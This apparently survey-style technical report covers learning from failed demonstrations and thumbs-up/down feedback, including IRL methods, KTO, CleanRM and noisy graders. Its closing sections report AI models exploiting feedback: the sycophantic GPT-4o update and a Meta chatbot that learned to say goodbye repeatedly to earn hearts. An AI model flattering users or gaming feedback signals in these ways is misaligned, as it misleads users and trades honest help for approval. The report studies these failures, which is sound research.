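Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum-entropy IRL, which matches the demonstrator's average feature totals. Let s_k be the average total of feature k in the successes, f_k its average in the failures, and m_k(π) its average under policy π. Their method maximizes

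H(π) + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k²,

subject to m_k(π) = s_k from the states where the successes began, and z_k = m_k(π) − f_k from the states where the failures began.

H(π) is the policy's entropy over a whole run, z_k is the policy's distance from the failures on feature k, and θ_k is the weight on that distance. The constant λ limits θ_k. For any policy, the best θ_k is z_k/λ, which turns the last two terms into Σ z_k²/(2λ). The method therefore matches the successes and rewards squared distance from the failures.

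Each feature's reward weight is the sum of a success weight and a failure weight, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It computes the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.
2. It lowers a feature's success weight if the policy produces more of that feature than the successes do, and raises it if the policy produces less.
3. It sets the failure weight to (m_k(π) − f_k)/λ.
4. It can also reduce λ gradually, so that the failures count for little at first.

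Suppose the successes always reach the target and never collide, while the failures reach it 90% of the time and always collide. If the current policy reaches the target half the time, collides half the time, and λ = 1, the failure weights are −0.4 for reaching the target and −0.5 for colliding. The −0.4 is a mistake, because it penalizes something the person wants. As the success weights pull the policy towards the successes, the failure weights move towards +0.1 and −1. They then penalize only colliding, which is the main difference between the failures and the successes.

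However, the squared distance doesn't distinguish between a policy that is better than the failures and one that is worse. If the failures collide 60% of the time and the initial policy collides 80% of the time, more collisions take the policy further from the failures, so the failure weight rewards them until the success weight outweighs it. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), which trains agents on fixed sets of expert and undesirable demonstrations, notes that terms for avoiding bad behaviour can make the optimization non-convex and much harder.

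The formulas also imply a limit that Shiarlis and colleagues do not mention. If successes and failures begin in the same states, the first constraint fixes m_k(π) at s_k, so z_k is always s_k − f_k. This makes the failure terms constant, so the exact solution is the policy that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would find. Failures can still help before the algorithm converges, or in states that the training runs never reach.

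### What the failures in the experiments were

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested their method in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward function for successes and another for failures, and generated demonstrations from the soft-optimal policy for each. In the first version, the failure function rewarded only collisions. In the second, it also rewarded reaching the target. In the third, the success function did not include the obstacle. Over 20 runs of 60 iterations, their method scored higher than ordinary IRL on the success function in all three versions. In the first version, it still scored higher when they increased the number of starting states for successes from 5 to 2,000 and kept 5 for failures.

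The researchers also recorded an expert driving a real telepresence robot towards a person 47 times. For safety, they staged 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. The true reward was unknown, so they ran ordinary IRL on each set, treated the two learned rewards as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, their method again earned more of the reward learned from the successes. The two methods did about equally well at avoiding the reward learned from the failures, so copying the successes was enough to avoid the staged behaviour. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of scores.

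The failed demonstrations in these tests come from demonstrators who skillfully pursue a bad goal. In real failures, the demonstrator usually has the right goal and goes wrong at some point, so most of what they do is worth copying.

### Demonstrators with a proficiency from −1 to +1

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh also criticise learning from failure because a failed demonstration may contain desirable behaviour. They give each demonstrator a proficiency, l, which is +1 for an expert and −1 for someone who pursues the opposite of the expert's reward.

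A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Lee and colleagues use one to represent the reward, which lets it depend on the features in a nonlinear way. To connect two demonstrators, they multiply the correlation between their rewards by

cos(90° × |l₁ − l₂|).

When the comparison is with an expert, this factor is 1 for another expert, 0.71 at a proficiency of 0.5, 0 at a proficiency of 0 and −1 at a proficiency of −1. The approximation used for fitting assumes that each demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for the expert's reward multiplied by this factor. A proficiency of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a temperature 1.41 times the expert's. At a proficiency of 0, the demonstrator acts at random and the learner ignores the data. At −1, every choice is evidence of what to avoid. The same scale covers averaging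 demonstrations, discarding them and avoiding what they show, but someone has to supply the proficiencies.

The tests used a 32-by-32 grid in which the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. Each demonstrator had a proficiency of either +1 or −1. The table gives the loss in value compared with the best policy, averaged over eight runs.

| Demonstrations | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
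| 10% negative | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 30% negative | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 50% negative | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| All positive, ordinary Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Negative demonstrations mostly helped when data were scarce, but the benefit was uneven. When half the demonstrations were negative, the loss rose from 0.17 with 40 demonstrations to 0.43 with 80. Using a nonlinear reward mattered far more than adding negative demonstrations, since maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward had a loss between 13.5 and 18.3. The negative demonstrators pursued the exact opposite of the reward, so the experiment avoids the problem of partly good failures that Lee and colleagues raised.

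### Joining labels on steps and on whole runs

A person who can label a run may also be able to point to the step that went wrong. MacGlashan, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two kinds of label. They assume that the person privately judges every step, with x = +1 for good and x = −1 for bad, and that these judgements follow the softmax likelihood. The probability that the person labels the whole run good is

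P(good run) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ Σ x)),

where φ sets how closely the overall label follows the majority of the step judgements. At φ = 0 the overall label is random.

The person reveals only some of the step judgements, so the algorithm uses expectation maximization to estimate the rest. It uses the current reward to sample possible values for the missing judgements and gives more weight to samples that make the overall label likely. It then adjusts the reward to make the weighted judgements more probable, and repeats.

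The paper's only result comes from one eight-step path. An agent reached its goal, a pink cell, but crossed a blue cell it should have avoided. The researchers marked the step into the blue cell bad, labelled the whole path good and set φ = 1. If the other seven steps were good, the sum is 6 and the probability of a good overall label is 0.9975.

Suppose the algorithm starts by giving each of four moves a probability of 0.25. The overall label then raises each unmarked step's probability of being good to about 0.53. If nobody had marked the bad step, the label would have raised this probability to about 0.49 for all eight steps, including the bad one. The mark therefore stops the algorithm from learning to cross the blue cell.

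After training, the agent preferred routes to the pink cell that avoided blue cells. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that earlier methods would have needed separate successful and failed demonstrations to teach this preference. They did not run those methods, add wrong labels or test with other people, so this one path is nearly all the evidence for the approach.

The majority rule also fits some failures badly. If seven good steps precede a fatal one, the model gives a bad overall label a probability of only 0.0025. Suppose a person gives that label anyway, and the algorithm had assigned each step a 0.9 probability of being good. After the update, the expected number of bad steps is 2.8 out of eight, and each step is equally likely to have been bad.

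*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) uses a model without hidden judgements, in which the probability that a run is labelled good is a logistic function of its summed step features. With suitable weights, one step can outweigh the rest. For example, if seven steps are worth +1 each and the last is worth −10, the sum is −3 and the probability of a good label is about 0.05.

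### What it costs to label only the whole run

The simplest way to use a label on a run is to copy it to every step. Suppose successful runs have eight good steps and failed runs have seven good steps and a bad one. If half the runs fail, 7 of every 15 good steps get a bad label. With labels of +1 and −1, good steps then average +0.07 and bad steps −1, so good steps still score higher on average. Under Wang and colleagues' bound for noisy labels, these error rates (e₊ = 7/15 for good steps and e₋ = 0 for bad ones) multiply the data needed by about 3.5. If 90% of the runs fail, the factor is about 79, and if they all fail, good and bad steps get identical labels.

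This calculation assumes that the wrong labels are spread evenly across the good steps. But a correct recovery after a mistake may occur mainly in runs that fail anyway. It would then be labelled bad almost every time, and collecting more runs would not correct the error.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analysed how much it helps to divide a run into equal segments and label each one. They assumed that each label is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. Their bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor

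exp(H r_max/(2m)),

where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest reward a step can have in either direction, and m is the number of segments. For 100 steps and a limit of 0.1, the factor is 148 with one label for the whole run and 2.7 with five segments. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid nearly this exponential growth in the worst case.

This is because the logistic function is flat at its ends. A total reward of 10 gets a good label 99.995% of the time and a total of 9 gets one 99.988% of the time, so the labels almost never distinguish them. Dividing the run into segments made little difference when the learner observed the total itself instead of a binary label. For binary labels, this favours Cui and Niekum's segment critiques over a single verdict on each demonstration.

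Other theory is more favourable to outcome labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with length, though these can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on reasoning systems, reports that step labels needed about 6.7 times fewer examples on 20-step chains and notes that this is consistent with the proof. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) also found that step labels worked better than outcome labels for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems, at every amount of data tested.

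### Weighting and ranking demonstrations

Two methods from 2019 used flawed demonstrations without assuming that failures were the opposite of good behaviour. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) attached a confidence score to state-action pairs, which is the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy instead of a worse one. The method weights each pair by its score divided by the share of the data that is optimal. If that share is a third, a pair with a confidence of 0.9 counts 2.7 times and one with a confidence of 0.1 counts 0.3 times. Bad behaviour therefore counts for less, but the method doesn't treat it as evidence of what to avoid.

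Wu and colleagues scored 20% of the state-action pairs and used the rest as unlabelled data. One of their methods trains a classifier to predict the missing scores. The other adds the non-optimal share of the data to the agent's own behaviour and matches this mixture to the demonstrations. Both did much better than unweighted imitation in simulated movement tasks, although the scores came from a pretrained classifier instead of people. A low score doesn't always mean a bad action, because the right recovery from a mistake scores low if the optimal policy would never reach that state.

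Scoring single pairs avoids the credit problem, but later researchers didn't always have such scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) tested Wu and colleagues' methods using each demonstrator's overall normalized reward as the confidence for all of that demonstrator's pairs, which treats a poor demonstrator's good steps as poor. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that methods that estimate confidence themselves can drift towards bad demonstrations when most demonstrations are bad.

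Learning from ranked demonstrations does not require most of them to be good. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a reward function to give higher total reward to better-ranked demonstrations. The reward function is meant to capture what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, so that an agent trained on it can outperform them all. With 12 ranked demonstrations per Atari game, the best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The agent scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235.

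To get enough training examples, T-REX compares short clips and assumes that a clip from a better run is the better clip. Some clips get the wrong label this way. In most games, Brown and colleagues reduced these errors by taking the clip from the better run at the same point or later, so that an early clip from a good run was never compared with a late clip from a bad one. In the driving game Enduro, training on short clips led to a score of zero, and they had to compare full runs.

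T-REX tolerated some wrong rankings. Workers on Mechanical Turk compared pairs of demonstrations, and the most common of the six answers for each pair was right 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

### How newer methods assign credit

By 2025, some robot-learning systems were using labels on whole runs to train a value function, and then using it to evaluate individual steps. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and the value function learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to succeed. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 85. That is five fewer than the expected 90, so the robot's recent actions have a positive advantage. If the prediction had risen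 to 130, they would have a negative advantage.

The system reduces each advantage to a binary mark and trains the policy on all the data, with the mark as an extra input. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, and setting the mark to "good" then directs it toward the good ones. Good steps in a failed run are still marked good, because other runs that reached the same point went on to succeed. Amin and colleagues report that the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Experts also corrected some of the robot's mistakes as it worked, so the outcome labels weren't its only source of feedback.

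*ValueFormer* (2026) tested the treatment of failed runs more directly, by training versions of a value model that differed only in the values assigned to frames from failed attempts. The task was a six-stage sandwich assembly by two robot arms. Validation loss was lowest when the values rose as in a success until the stage that failed, at less than a third of the loss of the next-best version. Setting values to zero made a collapse after four correct ingredients look much like a failure at the first. Part of the reduction in loss comes from easier targets, since the model no longer has to assign different values to openings that look the same.

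Other systems limit how they learn from failures. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses failures to train the value estimate but trains the policy to imitate only successes. *Learning from Failure* (2026) replaces the actions that caused a failure with corrected ones and trains on the repaired run.

The kind of failure used for training also matters. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compared training on 140 ordinary failures by a robot policy with training on 140 counterfactual failures, each alongside the same 580 successful replays of altered demonstrations. The model's values for successes were only 0.014 higher than for failures after training on ordinary failures, but 0.124 higher after training on counterfactual ones. A failure that closely resembles a success makes it easier to see which difference affected the outcome. However,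 the failures in the test set were also counterfactual, and the paper cautions that the comparison does not show that ordinary failures are ineffective in general.

Comparing outcomes gives almost no information when every attempt fails. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) examined household tasks in which all eight attempts in a group failed, and used a learned model to estimate whether each step had made progress. In one task, opening the fridge and taking the potato scored high, while attempts that did nothing scored near zero. Across all such groups in the first round of training, steps that moved to a new place, opened an object or handled one made up a fifth of the total but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. The model can identify these good steps only if its estimates of progress are right, because the outcomes can't be used to correct them.

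## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on language model responses

A user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs up or thumbs down labels one action in one state. The state is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and the action is the whole response. If the task ends with that response, no next state follows, so the response's Q-value is its reward, r(s, a). Positive circuits can't arise because the agent has no further steps in which to receive praise.

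The softmax likelihood doesn't work well for language model responses. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over for the soft value. The softmax likelihood also makes the probabilities of a good label add up to one across all possible responses, which would unrealistically imply that users reject nearly all of them. The logistic threshold model avoids both problems because it compares each response's reward only with a threshold, c(s).

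A developer can still use the other two views unchanged, treating each thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a reward of +1 or −1, or as a verdict that is correct except for occasional flips.

### Reward models that score one response at a time

A pointwise reward model takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a score, u. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer. They train it by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

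−log(logistic(u)) for a good label, and
−log(1 − logistic(u)) for a bad one.

With enough labels, logistic(u) approaches the share of users who approve of the response, so under the threshold model the score u estimates (r(s, a) − c(s))/α, where r(s, a) is the reward, c(s) is the users' standard, and α is their temperature. The standard is the same for every response to a prompt, so it matters only if a developer compares scores between prompts.

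In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained such a model on heart emojis from users of the Meta AI chatbot, counting responses with a heart as good and all others as bad. Only about 0.1% of responses received hearts, so they raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. This change adds about 4.7 to the ideal score of every response, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

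Counting a missing heart as a bad label is riskier. Most missing hearts probably mean that the user didn't bother to react, so the reward model partly learns when people bother. Still, it predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change Meta measured in how often users gave hearts.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a language model on good and bad labels without a separate reward model. They start from the usual objective, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref. This is normally the language model as it was before the training began. If the penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, the best policy is

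π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the soft-optimal policy again, except that it starts from the reference model's habits instead of treating all responses alike. Taking logarithms shows that any policy implies a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) drops the constant and the factor α, and defines the implied reward as

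ρ(s, a) = log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

If training has made a response 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, its implied reward is log 20, or about 3.0. KTO then adjusts the policy to maximize the average of

λ_D logistic(β(ρ − z₀)) over the good labels, and
λ_U logistic(β(z₀ − ρ)) over the bad ones.

The reference point z₀ is the divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average implied reward of the policy's current responses. The idea of a reference point comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to one. In training, z₀ discourages the policy from making a good response more likely only by moving away from the reference model in general, because z₀ then rises too and the response gains little relative to it.

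Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many new responses, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Every prompt in the batch therefore shares one reference point, even though users may expect more of some answers than of others.

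Two equally good responses no longer compete as they did under the softmax likelihood. Each starts with a tiny probability, so both can become a thousand times more likely by taking probability from the many unlabeled responses.

KTO also has no logarithm in front of its logistic functions. Its loss is symmetric when good and bad labels have equal weight and the reference point is fixed, so under those conditions KTO resists random label flips in the same way as the sum of probabilities in Xu and colleagues' algorithm. It is also just as slow to correct a confident mistake. When Ethayarajh and colleagues put the logarithm back, one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

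### What the weights and β do

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count, and both are 1 by default. When one kind of label is rare, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good labels 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good label for every ten bad ones and λ_U at 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. They suggest giving bad labels more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

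Unequal weights reduce the protection against flipped labels. In one experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and set the weight on good examples, λ_D, to 13.33 and the weight on bad examples, λ_U, to 1. With these weights, the average update makes a bad response more likely if more than 7% of its labels are wrong. Their proof that KTO favors the response preferred by the majority also assumes equal weights.

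The parameter β sets how quickly a label loses its effect as the policy moves away from the reference point. It doesn't measure how careful the raters are, although it resembles the rationality coefficient because it occupies the place of 1/α in the logistic function. When ρ equals z₀, the derivative for a good label is 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.125 at β = 0.5. When ρ is 10 above z₀, the derivatives are 0.020 and 0.003. A larger β therefore makes a label's effect stronger at first but also makes it fade sooner, which tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model.

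Ethayarajh and colleagues describe β as a degree of risk aversion. They recommend 0.1 in most cases, less if the model has already trained on the same data, and up to 0.5 if the reference model is very good. Their advice doesn't depend on how often raters make mistakes, so a calibration like Ghosal and colleagues' wouldn't give the right value for β.

### KTO's results in 2024 and since

In 2024, the main alternative to KTO was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses in which someone preferred one to the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they labeled the preferred response in each pair good and the other bad. KTO matched or outperformed DPO. The largest difference they highlight was on GSM8K, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's accuracy from 40.0% to 53.5%. Accuracy was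 still 50.0% when KTO was trained on only one response from each pair.

They also tried the simplest interpretation of a label, as a reward of +1 or −1, with a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. This matched DPO on every model except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter version of Llama, but it was sensitive to its settings.

Splitting preference pairs into separate "good" and "bad" responses is a questionable substitute for collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. A response that lost to a better one is labeled "bad" even if a user would have approved of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this split naive.

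Later comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for KTO over DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models from one family with the same code and data, changing only the algorithm. On GSM8K, KTO scored 51.2% and DPO 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but KTO scored 80.2% and DPO 83.9% at 7 billion. None of the 20 loss functions that Li compared at the smaller size, including KTO's, was significantly better than plain DPO. The training pairs came from the models' own attempts at mathematics problems, so these results provide little evidence about users' opinions.

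Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* that the data often mattered more than the algorithm. They trained models on human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. After preliminary training on both kinds of text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the human-written reference summary 68.5% of the time with DPO and 55.4% with KTO, according to an automatic judge. When they replaced the human judgments with a larger model's news summaries, treated as the preferred responses, KTO reached 83.0% and DPO 78.5%. Training only to imitate the larger model's summaries reached 83.4%.

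Researchers still use KTO when labels apply to individual outputs rather than pairs. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) bases its training method for code on KTO's loss.

### Error rates that vary from response to response

A single flip rate describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels poorly because some responses are easier to judge than others. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and the reply says 2 PM, nearly every rater will see the mistake. If a user asks for support, one rater may prefer practical steps and another sympathy. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses examples like these to argue that every response needs its own error rates, e₊ and e₋.

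They show what happens when a pointwise reward model trains on the noisy labels as they are. If e is the relevant error rate for a response, its expected loss is

clean loss + e × (flipped loss − clean loss),

where the clean loss uses the correct label and the flipped loss the opposite one. Suppose the model gives a good response a 0.9 probability of approval. The clean loss is 0.11 and the flipped loss 2.30. The expected loss is 0.33 if raters get this response wrong 10% of the time and 0.98 if they get it wrong 40% of the time. In the second case, the model can lower its loss by moving its prediction down to 0.6.

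This can reverse a ranking. If raters reject a good response 60% of the time and approve a bad one half the time, the good response gets a predicted approval of 0.4 and the bad one gets 0.5.

Noisy labels alone can't reveal the error rates. If 60% of the labels on a kind of response are good, the response may be good with e₊ = 0.4 or bad with e₋ = 0.6. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that developers have a small set of correct labels, from expert checks or repeated annotation. CleanRM uses them as follows:

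1. A neural network estimates e₊ and e₋ for each noisy example.
2. The algorithm writes good as 1 and bad as 0, and corrects each label with Sumyk and Kosovan's formula, using the estimated rates instead of fixed ones.
3. It matches the corrected examples to the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Matching two examples costs more if their labels differ or if their texts have different meanings.
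4. It adjusts the network to lower the total cost.
5. It trains the reward model with a loss corrected for the estimated rates.

If e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, the corrected loss for a good label is 1.29 times the ordinary loss for "good" minus 0.29 times the loss for "bad". The corrected loss, averaged over the label errors, equals the clean loss if the error rates are right and add up to less than 1.

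The theory is weaker on whether the third and fourth steps find the right error rates, so the case for CleanRM rests mainly on its experiments. With valid rates, the formula in the second step turns a good label into a number no smaller than 1 and a bad label into a number no larger than 0. Matching these numbers directly to clean labels of 1 and 0 would favor error rates of zero. The proof avoids this by averaging over the possible noisy labels for each response, but the data contain only one noisy label per response. The proof also assumes that the clean set has both good and bad examples close to every response, which is a strong assumption for a small set.

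### How CleanRM performed

Pan and colleagues converted the numerical scores in three public datasets into good and bad labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, using another reward model's predictions to set the chance of a flip for each response. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

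| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement disappeared when CleanRM used one error rate for every label. This is expected because the researchers made the noise vary between responses. CleanRM had the highest R² on each dataset, but some earlier methods had a lower mean absolute error. CleanRM didn't need many clean labels. On UltraFeedback, its R² stayed above 0.47 with 20% noise and only a fifth of the clean set.

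Two language models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B, were also trained against reward models learned from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, and a third model judged whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. On the HarmBench test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. LLaMA3.1-8B scored 0.522, 0.667 and 0.696, respectively.

These experiments show that CleanRM can undo noise generated by a program, but not how it would handle real raters' mistakes. The "correct" labels are also opinions, and in UltraFeedback they came from GPT-4.

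### When an automatic grader makes the mistakes

Language models also learn from good-or-bad verdicts from programs that, for example, run a model's code against tests. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors in these verdicts only slow learning down or can reverse it. They studied a common method in which the model writes several answers to each problem. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage in a policy gradient.

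The outcome depends on one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false negative rate) − (false positive rate).

The false negative rate is e₊ and the false positive rate is e₋, so J is the quantity by which Wang and colleagues divide to correct rewards. If p is the probability that the model answers wrongly, then on average p changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. A grader that passes 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.3, so the model still learns, only more slowly.

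Late in training, the delay can be long. If every correct answer passes, p eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the training time, so doubling t cuts the errors to a quarter. If some correct answers fail, p falls as 1/t, so doubling t only halves the errors.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the verdicts while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python code. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The theory also applies only if the model gets some answers right at the start, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

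The basic model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass at any given time. Suppose correct answers pass 90% of the time and most wrong answers 5%, but one rare kind of wrong answer passes 95% of the time. J starts out close to 0.85. But the rare kind earns the highest average reward, so training makes it more common. Once nearly all wrong answers are of this kind, J is about −0.05. Rad and colleagues note that error rates can drift this way as the model changes, and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

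### Mistakes that raters share

People can also be consistently wrong about one kind of answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

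A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish a test with the thumbs data removed, so the account doesn't show how much of the flattery those labels caused.

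Tests with users did not catch the problem. A small group tried the new model before its release and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the model. It had measured that reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test was likely to share any bias in the training labels.

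A simple calculation shows why the noise models in this report can't remove such a bias. Suppose an honest answer has a reward of 1 and a flattering one has a reward of 0.6, but flattery adds 0.8 to how good an answer seems to every rater. The flattering answer then seems to be worth 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the probabilities of a good label are:

| Assumption about the raters | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
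|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Temperature 0.5 and 10% flips | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Changing the temperature or the flip rate changes the gap between the two answers but never their order, so a learner that fits either one to the labels will still rank the flattering answer higher. Adding raters makes this error worse. At a temperature of 0.5, a majority of 25 raters would approve of the flattering answer about 98% of the time, so a learner that treats the majority label as correct would assign nearly all its probability to the wrong ranking.

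Error rates that vary between responses could describe a bias toward flattering answers, since e₋ would be high for those answers. But CleanRM has to learn the rates from its clean labels. If these come from repeated annotation by people who also favor flattering answers, CleanRM will treat their shared errors as correct labels. Experts could supply better labels if they don't share the bias.

Han and colleagues' chatbot shows that training can exploit a habit users share, even when the habit isn't a mistake. Users often gave hearts as they said goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The researchers trained versions of the chatbot on predicted hearts and on rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight given to the hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

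| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model had predicted hearts accurately for earlier versions, but none of those versions had been trained to get them.

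The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals positive feedback. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this bias. To address the goodbyes, they propose counting predicted hearts only when a response also gets a high helpfulness score from a model trained on expert annotators' comparisons.
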